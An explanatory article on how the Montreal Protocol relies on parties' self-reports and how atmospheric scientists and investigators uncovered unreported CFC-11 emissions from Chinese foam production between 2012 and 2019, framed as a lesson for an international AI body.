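# Self-reporting treaty secretariats and violations found by outside scientists: the CFC-11 case and its bearing on an international AI body

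## How the Montreal Protocol relies on its parties' own reports

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and trade of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its 198 parties (197 states and the European Union) check compliance mainly through self-reporting, in which each party supplies the figures that the others use to judge it. A small permanent staff in Nairobi, the Ozone Secretariat, collects the figures but has no power to inspect factories or ports. In 2018, atmospheric scientists outside the treaty's bodies showed that somebody was releasing the banned chemical CFC-11 in quantities that no party had reported. An international body for artificial intelligence might well start from national reports too, so it matters what such reports can reveal and what they leave out.

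### The ban and its exceptions

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers used to put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They react with almost nothing near the ground, which made them safe to handle but also lets them drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A free chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen. When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and release the chlorine, which can repeat this cycle thousands of times.

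Scientists first warned of damage to the ozone layer in the early 1970s, according to *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025), a report by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops and marine life. In 1985, governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that required research but no cuts in ozone-depleting substances. The Protocol followed two years later, with binding limits on some CFCs and on halons, which are used to put out fires. Article 5 gave developing countries a grace period, so they are called Article 5 parties.

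Later amendments lengthened the list of controlled substances, whose production and consumption the Protocol limits. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a substitute for CFCs that depletes less ozone, were added in 1992. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but warm the climate strongly. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it by November 2026. Developed countries had to phase out CFCs by 1 January 1996, and Article 5 parties by 1 January 2010.

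The ban has gaps, most of them deliberate. Parties could ask for "essential use" exemptions, which for years covered the propellant in asthma inhalers, and laboratories may still use small amounts. Chemical plants may make a controlled substance as feedstock, a raw material that they convert into something else. Recycled CFCs do not count as new production. The treaty also never required anyone to remove CFCs from existing products, so the stock in old foam and refrigerators, known as the bank, leaks legally for decades. Finding CFC-11 in the air in 2018 could therefore point to a violation only if the amount was too large for leaks from the bank to explain.

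### What goes into a yearly report

Article 7 of the Protocol requires each party to report its figures for each year by 30 September of the following year. For every controlled substance, the party states how much it produced, how much of that went into other chemicals as feedstock, how much it destroyed by approved methods, and how much it imported and exported. Parties to the Kigali Amendment must also report their factories' emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The article does not require parties to estimate emissions of any other substance.

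In most countries a National Ozone Unit, often a handful of officials in the environment ministry, compiles the report from import and export licences, customs records and returns from factories. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs a programme that helps these units meet their obligations. Licences are the most important source because many countries make none of these chemicals and report only imports. Of the 169 parties that had ratified the Kigali Amendment by November 2025, 162 had told the Secretariat that they had a licensing system for HFCs.

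Two formulas turn the raw figures into the numbers that the treaty limits:

- production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock
- consumption = production + imports − exports

Suppose a country's factories make 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22. A plastics plant turns 300 tonnes of it into other products and an incinerator destroys 50, so the country's production under the treaty is 650 tonnes. It also imports 200 tonnes and exports 150, so its consumption is 650 + 200 − 150 = 700 tonnes. To add up different chemicals, officials then weight each by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which is how much ozone it destroys per tonne relative to CFC-11. The weight for HCFC-22 is 0.055, which gives 38.5 ODP-tonnes. Officials weight HFCs by their warming effect instead, which gives a result in tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

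If one factory makes another 100 tonnes without reporting it and sells it to local repair shops, the report still shows 700 tonnes and its figures still add up. If the factory instead ships the 100 tonnes abroad and the buyer's government records the import, the two countries' reports will differ by 100 tonnes, and somebody comparing them can notice. The accounting therefore provides a cross-check on declared trade but hardly any on goods that stay in the country. Newly imported refrigerant also counts as "consumption" while it is still sitting in a warehouse, and if somebody releases it five years later, no formula records the release.

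### The Secretariat and the bodies around it

With these 198 reports, the Secretariat can see which parties are late, redo the arithmetic, and compare the result with each party's limit. It can also compare one party's declared exports with another's declared imports and ask both about any difference. It puts the results into a yearly data report, which goes to both the full meeting of the parties and the committee that handles non-compliance, according to the Ozone Secretariat's list of papers for the November 2026 meeting.

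Outsiders can also do some of this from the published totals, but the Secretariat publishes the figures by group of chemicals, so a reader cannot see how much CFC-11 a country declared. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, expressed concern in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) that production of HCFCs in the Article 5 parties had exceeded their consumption every year since 2014. By the formula above, the group as a whole must have declared more exports than imports. Developed countries may have bought the surplus, or some of it may have gone to Article 5 countries whose customs officers never recorded it. The totals are consistent with both explanations, and settling the matter would require the parties' shipment records, which are not public.

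The Secretariat has a small staff. The Ozone Secretariat's *Proposed budgets for 2026 and 2027 of the Trust Fund* (2025) lists 17 posts, nine professional and eight in general service, which serve both the Vienna Convention and the Protocol. One programme officer handles monitoring and compliance and another handles data. UNEP's vacancy notice *Programme Management Officer, P4* (2026) suggests that compliance work is thinly staffed, because the person appointed would prepare the papers on non-compliance and write to parties about their cases while also leading the technical work on energy efficiency, refrigerant management and cooling.

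The Secretariat also has few staff for scientific work. It told the parties that one professional, the Senior Environmental Affairs Officer, had done most of its substantive scientific and technical work to date, with interns, a UN volunteer and other staff helping on routine tasks. It called this unsustainable and asked for a science officer, whose duties would include supporting work on monitoring controlled substances, at a cost of $89,100 for the first half-year. The parties appear to have refused, at least for 2026. The Secretariat had proposed $1,920,000 for staff, but the approved line in the Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative financial report for the year 2026 as at 30 April 2026* (2026) is $1,830,900, exactly $89,100 less.

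The approved budget for 2026 was $5,912,612, less than either version the Secretariat had proposed. About half of it pays for conference services and for the travel of delegates and experts from developing countries. None of it pays for inspection or audit, because the treaty gives the Secretariat neither task. Parties are also slow to pay. At the end of April 2026 they owed $5.3 million, including $1.6 million for earlier years. For 2027 the Secretariat had outlined budgets of $6,047,195 and $6,364,160, both with a full year of the science officer's salary. The parties adopted a 2027 budget in Kigali in November 2026, but the Secretariat announced it without giving a figure, so it is unclear whether the post was funded. The parties did economize at that meeting by cutting a day from the 2027 session of their working group and agreeing to use translation software for documents.

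Three assessment panels of outside experts hold most of the treaty's scientific knowledge. The Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) reviews the state of the ozone layer and measurements of gases in the air; its latest full review is NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) studies industries, substitutes and costs, and the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies the effects of ultraviolet light on people and ecosystems. The panels write full assessments every four years and answer the parties' questions in between. The parties have also asked them to draw attention to any significant development. The panels have no mandate to judge whether a particular state has complied.

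Since 1990 the Multilateral Fund has paid Article 5 parties the extra costs of complying with the treaty. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years. Averaged over the three years, that is nearly forty times the Secretariat's yearly budget. (TEAP had put the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).) The Fund's longer agreements with countries typically make the next payment depend on an independent verification of the country's figures. These verifications are the closest thing the Protocol has to an audit, but they are done for the body that pays the subsidies and check only what the particular agreement covers.

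### How a case of non-compliance starts and ends

The parties set up a non-compliance procedure in 1992 and revised it in 1998. A party that doubts another's compliance can write to the Secretariat with supporting evidence. The Secretariat forwards the complaint to the other party, which normally has three months to reply. A party can also report itself if it finds that it cannot comply despite its best efforts. The Secretariat may also ask a party for information on its own initiative if it becomes aware of possible non-compliance while preparing its report. If the party does not answer within three months, or diplomatic contacts fail to settle the matter, the Secretariat must tell the parties and refer the case to the Implementation Committee.

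Scientists, companies and campaign groups cannot open a case. They can publish, or write to the Secretariat, and hope that somebody with standing takes it up. Whether a journal article counts as something the Secretariat learns "in the course of preparing its report" is arguable, though nothing in the procedure prevents the Secretariat from asking a party about one. A harder obstacle is that every case must concern a named party, so evidence that a gas is coming from somewhere in the northern hemisphere is not enough to open one.

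The Implementation Committee consists of ten parties, chosen by region, and meets twice a year. It can ask for more information through the Secretariat, but it can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. It then recommends a course of action to the full meeting of the parties, which decides whether to offer assistance, issue a formal caution, or suspend rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in the substance concerned. The committee's 2026 meetings were budgeted at $230,000, including travel for the members whom the budget supports. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a dispute over who should represent Eastern Europe on the committee delayed the close of the November 2025 meeting late into the night, and the parties had to plan a special meeting for July 2026 to settle it.

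### What the system catches

As a way of collecting reports, the system works well, and few treaties have such high reporting rates. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) records that 194 of the 198 parties had reported their 2024 data by 31 October 2025, 170 of them by the September deadline. The parties declared the other four (Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe) in breach of their reporting duty until they submitted their data.

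The same meeting adopted all nine decisions that the Implementation Committee had proposed, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported. Four of them concerned countries that had exceeded their limits on HFCs:

| Party | Year | Consumption it reported (tonnes CO2-equivalent) | Its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | 2024 | 1,773,126 | 399,935 |
| Zambia | 2024 | 857,857 | 699,513 |
| Tajikistan | 2023 | 457,613 | 424,270 |
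| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 2024 | 45,975 | 25,280 |

In all four cases, the evidence against the party was its own report. The response was mild. Saint Vincent explained its non-compliance and submitted a plan to return to compliance in 2035. The parties cautioned it and asked for a revised plan, but agreed to keep treating it as a party in good standing, with international assistance, as long as it works towards its targets. A sensible argument for this leniency is that a government is more likely to admit a violation if it expects help rather than punishment. The argument is strongest for small countries that import refrigerants and lack staff, and weak for a government or factory that profits from concealing violations.

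North Korea has faced a harsher response. For 2021 it reported HCFC production of 24.81 ODP-tonnes against a promised ceiling of 24.80, and consumption of 58.03 against 58.00. The parties recorded even these small overshoots. North Korea exceeded its limits by more in 2023 and 2024, and did not answer repeated requests for an explanation and a new plan. In November 2025 the parties suspended all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and other parties. Unless the parties decide otherwise, the suspension will last until North Korea returns to compliance, which the Committee is to assess from the data North Korea reports under Article 7.

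This record cannot show how many parties cheat, because the decisions name only countries that reported late or reported a number above their limit. A party that submitted a false number below its limit would be listed as compliant. The same caution applies to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a tenth-anniversary briefing, which states that almost all parties had met their first HFC targets. That is very probably true of the figures they submitted. Scientists have independent evidence that the Protocol as a whole has succeeded, since they can measure the decline of the main CFCs in the air and the slow healing of the ozone layer, but these global measurements do not confirm any single country's report.

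### Four ways a report can be wrong

Probably the most common fault in these reports is that the state itself does not know the correct figures, and the treaty's records contain many examples. In November 2025 the parties let eleven countries correct figures for past years that help to set their present limits. Guinea's HCFC consumption for 2009 fell from 21.77 ODP-tonnes to 1.03, so the old figure was about twenty times too high. Nigeria's HFC consumption for 2020 rose from 2.6 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent to 13.3 million. Upward revisions like Nigeria's deserve scrutiny because a higher figure for a base year gives a country more room later, and the Committee does ask for documents before it recommends a change. Guinea, though, gained nothing, because it raised its HFC figures at the same time and the two corrections almost cancel out under the formula for its group of countries. Bad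 records are therefore a more likely explanation than bad faith in Guinea's case.

A government might know the correct figure and report a false one. The Secretariat's checks would catch this only if the report conflicted with other data, for example by leaving out an export that the importing country declared. The Committee could visit only if the government invited it. Another party might know from its own intelligence or traders that the report was false and could file a complaint, but it would have to be willing to accuse another government in writing.

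**A firm misleads the state.** A plant may hold a permit to make a chemical as feedstock and sell part of it for other uses, or a workshop may produce without any permit. The government then reports a false total in good faith. It is still responsible under the Protocol, because each party undertakes to ensure that its national total stays within the limit. The secretariat in Nairobi would find it hard to tell this government from one that lies, since both submit the same figure on the same form. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the country's inspectors looked and what they did with what they found.

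A complete and honest report can still omit important figures because the rules do not require them. Parties do not have to declare how much CFC-11 leaks from old buildings or how much of a feedstock escapes from the pipes of a chemical plant, and Article 7 does not call for an inventory of banks. The Multilateral Fund is now helping 127 countries draw up inventories of used or unwanted substances. In 2025 the parties also asked TEAP to estimate the worldwide quantity of used and unwanted refrigerants, which suggests that the yearly reports do not contain that figure.

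Each fault needs a different remedy. Training and money help a government that lacks information, and domestic inspectors can catch a firm that lies. A missing rule needs an amendment or a decision of the parties. Deliberate concealment by a state needs evidence from outside that state. The parties have been slow to make even the easier fixes. At the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, they negotiated over better licensing, data reporting and action against illegal trade, but failed to agree even on extra tools for voluntary use and postponed the subject to 2027.

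## How scientists found unreported CFC-11, 2012 to 2018

The parties declared almost no CFC-11 production in their yearly reports, so the Secretariat had no reason from those reports to suspect that anybody was still making it. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had risen by about a quarter after 2012, and argued that unreported production was the most likely cause. Montzka and most of his co-authors worked at or with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US government's agency for weather, oceans and climate. They relied on atmospheric measurements that NOAA had been making for four decades for other reasons.

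### Two networks older than the treaty

NOAA staff began filling flasks with air at six sites in 1977, ten years before governments agreed on the Protocol. They and their partners now fill flasks about once a week at 15 sites, according to NOAA's data guide, *Chlorofluorocarbon-11 (CCl3F)*. A laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, analyses the samples. Since 1986 NOAA has also run automatic instruments, beginning with Mauna Loa in Hawaii and the South Pole, and five stations now take hourly measurements. Most of the sites are on islands, coasts, mountains or polar ice. Staff fill the flasks when the wind blows from a clean direction, so that the air is typical of a whole band of the globe. CFC-11 lasts long enough for winds to mix it through the atmosphere, so a dozen remote sites are enough to follow the global average.

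NOAA funds the work as part of its climate research. The US National Science Foundation provides logistics at the South Pole and in Greenland, and institutes in Australia, Canada, Ireland and Israel help with the flasks.

The second network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), began in 1978 to determine how long CFCs survive in the air. If something destroyed them near the ground within a few years, little would reach the ozone layer. The chemical industry paid at first because it wanted to be ready to invent replacements for chemicals that governments seemed likely to ban, according to MIT, where the network's co-founder Ronald Prinn works. Within three years, the scientists had found that most of these gases reached the stratosphere. NASA then became the main funder, and many host countries now help fund their own stations. MIT more recently counted 15 primary stations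 and more than 20 sponsors and participating institutions.

AGAGE's first instruments measured five gases four times a day. *History of chemically and radiatively important atmospheric gases* (Prinn, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) reports that by 2018 the network was measuring more than 50 gases, and five of its stations were each taking 36 measurements of CFC-11 a day. Measuring this often catches brief plumes of polluted air, which weekly flask sampling is meant to avoid. Scientists later used these plumes to trace the CFC-11 to a region. The two networks work independently, with their own calibration standards, and regularly compare results, especially in American Samoa, where both take measurements. If an instrument or standard drifted in one network, that network's results would begin to disagree with the other's.

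Nobody could have been looking for treaty violations in 1977 or 1978, because the treaty did not yet exist. The networks' scientists do have ties to the treaty. The Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel uses data from both networks, and Montzka helped write its later report on the case, Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues' *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (2021). But neither the panel nor the Secretariat runs the instruments or decides what they measure.

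### From concentrations to emissions

The instruments measure a concentration. In 2016 the global average for CFC-11 was about 230 parts per trillion (ppt), or 230 molecules of it in every trillion molecules of air. To find out how much CFC-11 people released, scientists use a mass balance. The total mass in the atmosphere, called the burden, grows through emissions and shrinks as ultraviolet light destroys the gas in the stratosphere. Montzka (2020), in *The surprising case of CFC-11*, wrote the balance as:

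- yearly change in burden = emissions − (burden ÷ lifetime)

Moving the last term to the other side gives what the scientists want to know:

- emissions = yearly change in burden + (burden ÷ lifetime)

The lifetime of a gas is the average time a molecule of it survives in the atmosphere. Montzka and colleagues mostly used 57.5 years for CFC-11, which means the atmosphere destroys about 1.7 per cent of the CFC-11 in it each year. If all emissions stopped, the concentration would fall by that percentage every year. If it falls more slowly, something must still be releasing the gas, and scientists can calculate how much from the difference between the two rates.

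The calculation also needs a factor to convert concentration into mass. *Uncertainty analysis of projections of ozone-depleting substances* (Velders and Daniel, 2014) gives a formula for how many ppt one kilogram of a gas adds: 1.07 × 5.68 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ the gas's molecular weight in kilograms per mole. The 1.07 adjusts for CFC-11 being more concentrated near the ground, where the instruments are, than in the atmosphere as a whole. For CFC-11, with a molecular weight of 0.1374, each ppt corresponds to about 22,600 tonnes.

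From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell by 2.1 ppt a year, which was 0.85 per cent, so the average over those years must have been about 247 ppt. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 it fell by only 1.0 ppt a year. The sum for the two periods, in thousands of tonnes, is:

| | 2002–2012 | Mid-2015 to mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Burden (247 and 230 ppt × 22.6) | 5,582 | 5,198 |
| Destroyed each year (burden ÷ 57.5) | 97.1 | 90.4 |
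| Yearly change in burden | −47.5 | −22.6 |
| Emissions | 49.6 | 67.8 |

By this estimate emissions rose by about 18,000 tonnes a year. The published figure is 13,000. The estimate is higher mainly because it treats the atmosphere as one well-mixed box. Velders and Daniel point out that a constant factor such as 1.07 ignores changes in circulation. It also ignores the years that air takes to reach the parts of the stratosphere where CFC-11 breaks down. Between 2002 and 2012, the air arriving there had left the ground when concentrations were higher, so the atmosphere was destroying more CFC-11 than the surface readings imply, and emissions must have been somewhat above 50,000 tonnes. After 2012, concentrations in the stratosphere were still falling in response to the earlier, faster decline at the surface. The total burden therefore fell faster than the surface readings suggest, which makes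 the simple estimate too high for those years. The periods also differ slightly, because the published average covers 2014 to 2016.

Montzka and colleagues dealt with the lag by using a three-box model, with one box for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere, one for the stratosphere, and set rates of air exchange between them. They checked it against a twelve-box model, which gave much the same emissions from 2014 onwards.

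The lifetime is the least certain number in the calculation, with a likely range of 43 to 67 years, but it affects the estimated rise in emissions much less than their estimated level. Using a lifetime of 52 years in the table would raise the two emission figures to about 60,000 and 77,000 tonnes, but the difference between them would still be 17,000 to 18,000 tonnes. In the published estimate, the whole range of lifetimes adds only 1,500 tonnes either way to the uncertainty of the rise.

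### A decline that slowed by half

The slowdown was unexpected. With production over, the bank of CFC-11 in old foam and equipment should have released less each year as it emptied, and the concentration should have fallen at an increasing rate. NOAA's *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), a fact sheet issued with the paper, put the expected decline for 2015 to 2017 at 2.5 ppt a year, but the measured decline was 1.1 ppt a year.

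Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had averaged 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes from 2014 to 2016. The rise was therefore 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25 ± 13 per cent. These are top-down estimates, worked out from concentrations in the air, and they owe nothing to what governments declare. The paper sets them beside the production that parties had reported to the Secretariat for all uses, including feedstock:

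| Year | Emissions, three-box model (thousand tonnes) | Reported production (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 54.4 | 31.8 |
| 2006 | 50.8 | 10.9 |
| 2007 | 51.6 | 2.8 |
| 2010 | 51.1 | 0.4 |
| 2012 | 50.9 | 0.3 |
| 2013 | 58.7 | 0.0 |
| 2014 | 68.9 | 0.1 |
| 2016 | 68.0 | no figure given |

The paper describes reported production as close to zero since 2006, though on these figures that is roughly true only from 2007. Some emissions were still expected, since CFC-11 was leaking from the bank, the stock held in existing foam and equipment. The rise in emissions needed explaining because nobody had declared any new supply.

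Emissions before 2012 are also hard to explain. Reported production fell from 31,800 tonnes to almost nothing, yet emissions hardly changed, and the concentration did not begin to fall faster as forecasters had expected. Montzka and colleagues acknowledged a gap in the understanding of CFC-11 that went back to the early 2000s. Perhaps somebody was already producing a smaller amount in secret, or perhaps the forecasters had misjudged how quickly banks leak. The figure of 13,000 tonnes is the increase over a flat average, but emissions should have been falling. In 2020, Montzka estimated that emissions exceeded what the bank alone should have released by 25,000 to 30,000 tonnes a year.

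### Could anything else explain it?

Instrument error was the easiest explanation to dismiss. NOAA has three measurement systems for CFC-11, with two different kinds of detector, and all three recorded the slowdown. From 2008 to 2012, one set of NOAA's readings fell about 0.2 ppt a year faster than the AGAGE network's, but the difference became negligible after NOAA revised its calibration scale in 2016. Even the earlier difference was much smaller than the unexplained change of about 1 ppt a year. Matt Rigby, a co-author who also works with AGAGE, wrote on his research group's blog that AGAGE's data had since supported the result (Rigby, in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*).

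A change in atmospheric circulation was a much more serious rival explanation. If air carried less CFC-11 into the stratosphere for a few years, less of it would break down and the concentration would fall more slowly, even with no change in emissions. This was plausible because scientists had documented recent changes in stratospheric winds, and there was a strong El Niño in late 2015 and early 2016. El Niño is a periodic warming of the Pacific that disturbs circulation worldwide.

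The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres counts against a general weakening of transport into the stratosphere as the explanation. Most CFC-11 comes from the northern hemisphere and takes about a year to mix across the equator, so the north always has slightly more, and the gap widens when northern emissions rise. The measured gap grew by 50 per cent after 2012, back to a size last seen in the late 1990s, when factories were still legally making CFC-11. Weaker transport would have slowed the decline in both hemispheres without widening the gap.

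Montzka and colleagues tested whether slower mixing of air across the equator could explain the growing north–south difference in CFC-11. They calculated that the mixing time would have had to lengthen from 1.1 to 1.7 years. Such a slowdown would also have increased the north–south differences in two other industrial gases, HCFC-22 and HFC-134a, but from these gases they found that any change in mixing was under 10 per cent. Other long-lived gases that break down in the stratosphere, including CFC-12 and CFC-113, showed no change as large or as lasting as the one in CFC-11. Several gases did deviate briefly from their trends in 2015, which may well have been due to circulation, but only CFC-11 still deviated in 2016.

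The scientists also tested circulation directly, using two detailed computer models of the atmosphere driven by weather records. When they held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the real one and the gap between the hemispheres did not grow. When they put in the full rise from the three-box model, the simulated concentration fell too slowly. Circulation had therefore contributed to the slower decline, and they concluded that the true rise in emissions might be as little as half of 13,000 tonnes. The simulated gap between the hemispheres also depended on details such as where the emissions were placed on the map, and was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the measured gap. So the models were better evidence that emissions had risen than of how much they had risen. In 2020 Montzka gave a revised conclusion, not yet published, that some of the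 original runs had exaggerated the effect of circulation, which accounted for less than a tenth of the rise.

The last direct evidence came from Mauna Loa. In autumn, winds sometimes carry polluted air from Asia to Hawaii, and samples of it contain extra HCFC-22, dichloromethane (an industrial solvent) and carbon monoxide. Those samples had no matching excess of CFC-11 from 2009 to 2012, but they did after 2012. A change in the stratosphere would be unlikely to put CFC-11 into the same plumes as factory pollution.

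The extra gas could still have been old CFC-11 leaking from the bank, in which case nobody had broken the treaty. But the leakage would have had to speed up dramatically. The paper put the bank at 1,420,000 tonnes in 2008, so that year's emissions of 55,000 tonnes were just under 4 per cent of it. If nobody made any more, eight years of emissions would have reduced the bank to about 960,000 tonnes by the start of 2016, and the 68,000 tonnes emitted that year would be about 7 per cent. Foam does not normally start leaking at nearly twice the rate. The size of the bank is very uncertain, and Chipperfield and colleagues cite an analysis that puts it between 900,000 and 2,300,000 tonnes in 2018. A larger bank makes the percentages smaller, but old foam scattered across many countries would still have had to release a quarter more gas within about two years. The panel also concluded in 2021 that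 the bank had not caused the rise.

Demolishing buildings releases CFC-11 from their insulation, and more of these buildings come down every year. But the resulting increase in emissions should be small and gradual, and appear first in the rich countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s. Atmospheric measurements indicated that US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014, and a rougher update found no substantial increase after that. Stockpiles of liquid CFC-11 were another possible source, but NOAA's fact sheet describes them as too small to support substantial new uses.

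Chemical plants can also make some CFC-11 by accident when they produce HCFC-22. The paper offers less evidence about this source. The researchers expected the amounts to be fairly small and thought that plants would capture and recycle or destroy most of the CFC-11, but they had no factory measurements to confirm this. The Protocol requires parties to report even accidental production, so their figures would still have been incomplete if this were the explanation.

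Montzka and colleagues inferred unreported production largely by elimination. Each step is persuasive, and the hemispheric gap and the Hawaiian plumes are hard to explain without new emissions. The step from emissions to production is weaker because it depends on judgements about how foam, buildings and chemical plants release CFC-11, so they wrote that their findings "suggest" new production.

### Five years from rise to publication

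Chipperfield and colleagues date the start of the rise to 2013. The paper that reported the rise appeared online in *Nature* on 16 May 2018, more than five years after the start of 2013. According to the three-box figures, emissions from 2013 to 2016 exceeded the earlier average by a total of about 45,000 tonnes, and they stayed high in 2017.

Much of the delay was unavoidable with this method. The estimate for 2013 was 58,700 tonnes with an uncertainty of 5,300, a range that still included the old average of 54,000. The first clear jump came in 2014. Calculating a year's emissions requires data up to the middle of the following year, which is why the paper has no estimate for 2017. The scientists therefore could not have had a figure for 2014 before mid-2015, and one high year might have been due to unusual weather. They had to wait until mid-2016 to see whether the rise lasted through a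 second year.

They then spent time on the circulation question. In 2017 the group presented its results at NOAA's annual meeting, in slides titled *The continued slowdown in the decline of atmospheric CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues). The slides already contain most of the later argument: a rise of about 15,000 tonnes a year, the wider gap between the hemispheres, and the remark that such an increase was "very difficult to reconcile with reported production". They also attribute part of the slowdown to circulation but give no figure. They do not include the Hawaiian plumes, which strengthened the case considerably. *Nature* received the manuscript on 7 November 2017 and accepted it on 19 March 2018, so review and publication took just over six months of the five years.

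The parties might have learned of the unreported CFC-11 sooner. They had asked their assessment panels to draw attention to significant developments, and an anomaly was public in 2017. But if scientists had suggested that somebody was breaking one of the most successful environmental treaties, and then found that wind explained the anomaly, they would have damaged their credibility with the governments they needed to convince. Waiting for a second and third year of data was probably right. It is harder to justify making the treaty body wait through six months of review, since the scientists could have warned the panel confidentially before publication.

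In a 2018 interview for Boulder Weekly's *Scientific mystery*, Montzka said that the network could detect unusual increases "fairly early". That is a reasonable claim compared with the treaty's own reporting system, which had detected nothing, but the speed of detection depends on the size of the violation. The measurements alone left an uncertainty of 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes in a single year's emissions, so the scientists could detect a rise of 13,000 tonnes within a few years. A steady 2,000 tonnes a year from one secret plant might have gone unnoticed for far longer, or never been detected.

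### What the paper could not show

The researchers said their data did not allow a robust identification of the origin of the CFC-11, though the plumes at Mauna Loa suggested a source in eastern Asia. They thought Japan less likely, because air from its industrial regions had reached Hawaii in samples with low CFC-11 as well as in those with high CFC-11. They also made a rough estimate for China, the region's largest producer and user of HCFCs, using existing estimates of its HCFC-22 emissions and the ratio of CFC-11 to HCFC-22 in the Hawaiian samples. The result was 30,000 to 40,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year for 2014 to 2017, which was 10,000 to 35,000 tonnes more than earlier estimates for China in 2008 and 2009. That increase could be anywhere from most of the global rise to several times as much, and the calculation assumes that both gases came from the same places in fixed proportions.

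Scientists also could not tell from air samples which firms or uses the CFC-11 came from. A molecule of CFC-11 from a foam factory is identical to one from a leaking chiller, and a sample taken on a Hawaiian volcano mixes air from thousands of kilometres of coastline. The use matters because it determines how much CFC-11 producers must have made to account for the emissions. A spray can releases its gas almost at once, but insulating foam holds most of it for decades. Montzka estimated in 2020 that if the new CFC-11 had gone into foam, excess emissions of 25,000 to 30,000 tonnes a year implied production of 50,000 to 100,000 tonnes, most of which had yet to leak out.

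These gaps were serious because the Protocol limits production and consumption, while the scientists had measured emissions. Its non-compliance procedure also requires a named party, so although the parties had strong evidence in May 2018 that somebody had broken the ban, they could not bring a case against anyone.

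## How the source was traced to eastern China, 2018 to 2019

In the year after the *Nature* paper appeared, people outside the treaty bodies traced much of the new CFC-11 to China in two ways. Campaigners and newspaper reporters asked Chinese foam makers which chemicals they used and got answers within weeks. Atmospheric scientists used measurements made in South Korea and Japan to work out where the gas was coming from and how much of it there was, which took a year.

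### What the foam makers admitted

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) had good reason to look at China's foam industry. CFC-11 was once a common blowing agent, the substance that fills insulating foam with bubbles, and China has the world's largest market for polyurethane foam. Foam makers mix two liquids, known in the trade as the black agent and the white agent. Suppliers often add the blowing agent to the white agent before selling it, so a foam factory can use CFC-11 without buying it separately.

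Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency searched the internet and found 25 firms that made foam or sold its ingredients (UPI, 2018). They spoke to 21, and people at 18 of those said their companies used CFC-11. *Blowing It* (2018), the agency's report on these 18 companies in ten provinces, came out on 9 July, two days before a working group of the parties met in Vienna.

One company admitted keeping a stock of the legal alternative "just for show" when inspectors came, according to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018). A CFC-11 seller guessed that the chemical made up 70 per cent of the blowing agent used in China, and another firm's representative thought that it outsold the legal alternative ten to one. According to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”*, another company told the investigators that local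 officials telephoned before inspections so that it could shut the factory. Fines ranged from 5,000 to 1 million yuan, or about $750 to $150,000.

The EIA used these conversations and market data to estimate that China had emitted between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 to 2017. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang 2024) pointed out that this fell within the 8,000 to 18,000 tonnes that Montzka and colleagues had given for the global rise. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the EIA already knew the atmospheric figure and relied on little more than traders' guesses about how much of the industry used CFC-11. If the true share was half as large, the estimate would halve too. The 18 firms out of 21 also cannot represent an industry of about 3,500 small and medium-sized enterprises, because the investigators had picked firms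 that they could find online and that would talk to strangers. The interviews were therefore poor evidence of the total size of the practice, although they were good evidence that it existed in many places.

### Why anyone would return to a banned chemical

The companies told the EIA that CFC-11 made better foam and was cheaper than HCFC-141b, the main legal blowing agent in China. One company put the difference at 1,000 yuan (about $150) a tonne. The EIA suggested that two regulatory changes had widened the price gap. In 2012, China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings, which increased demand for blowing agents. In 2013, it began to restrict the supply of HCFC-141b, as the Protocol required, and CFC-11 emissions began to rise the same year.

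If this explanation is right, the treaty's limits on HCFC-141b helped create a black market in CFC-11, a more harmful chemical. The yearly reports would have shown China's consumption of HCFC-141b falling, as the Protocol required, but not the black market.

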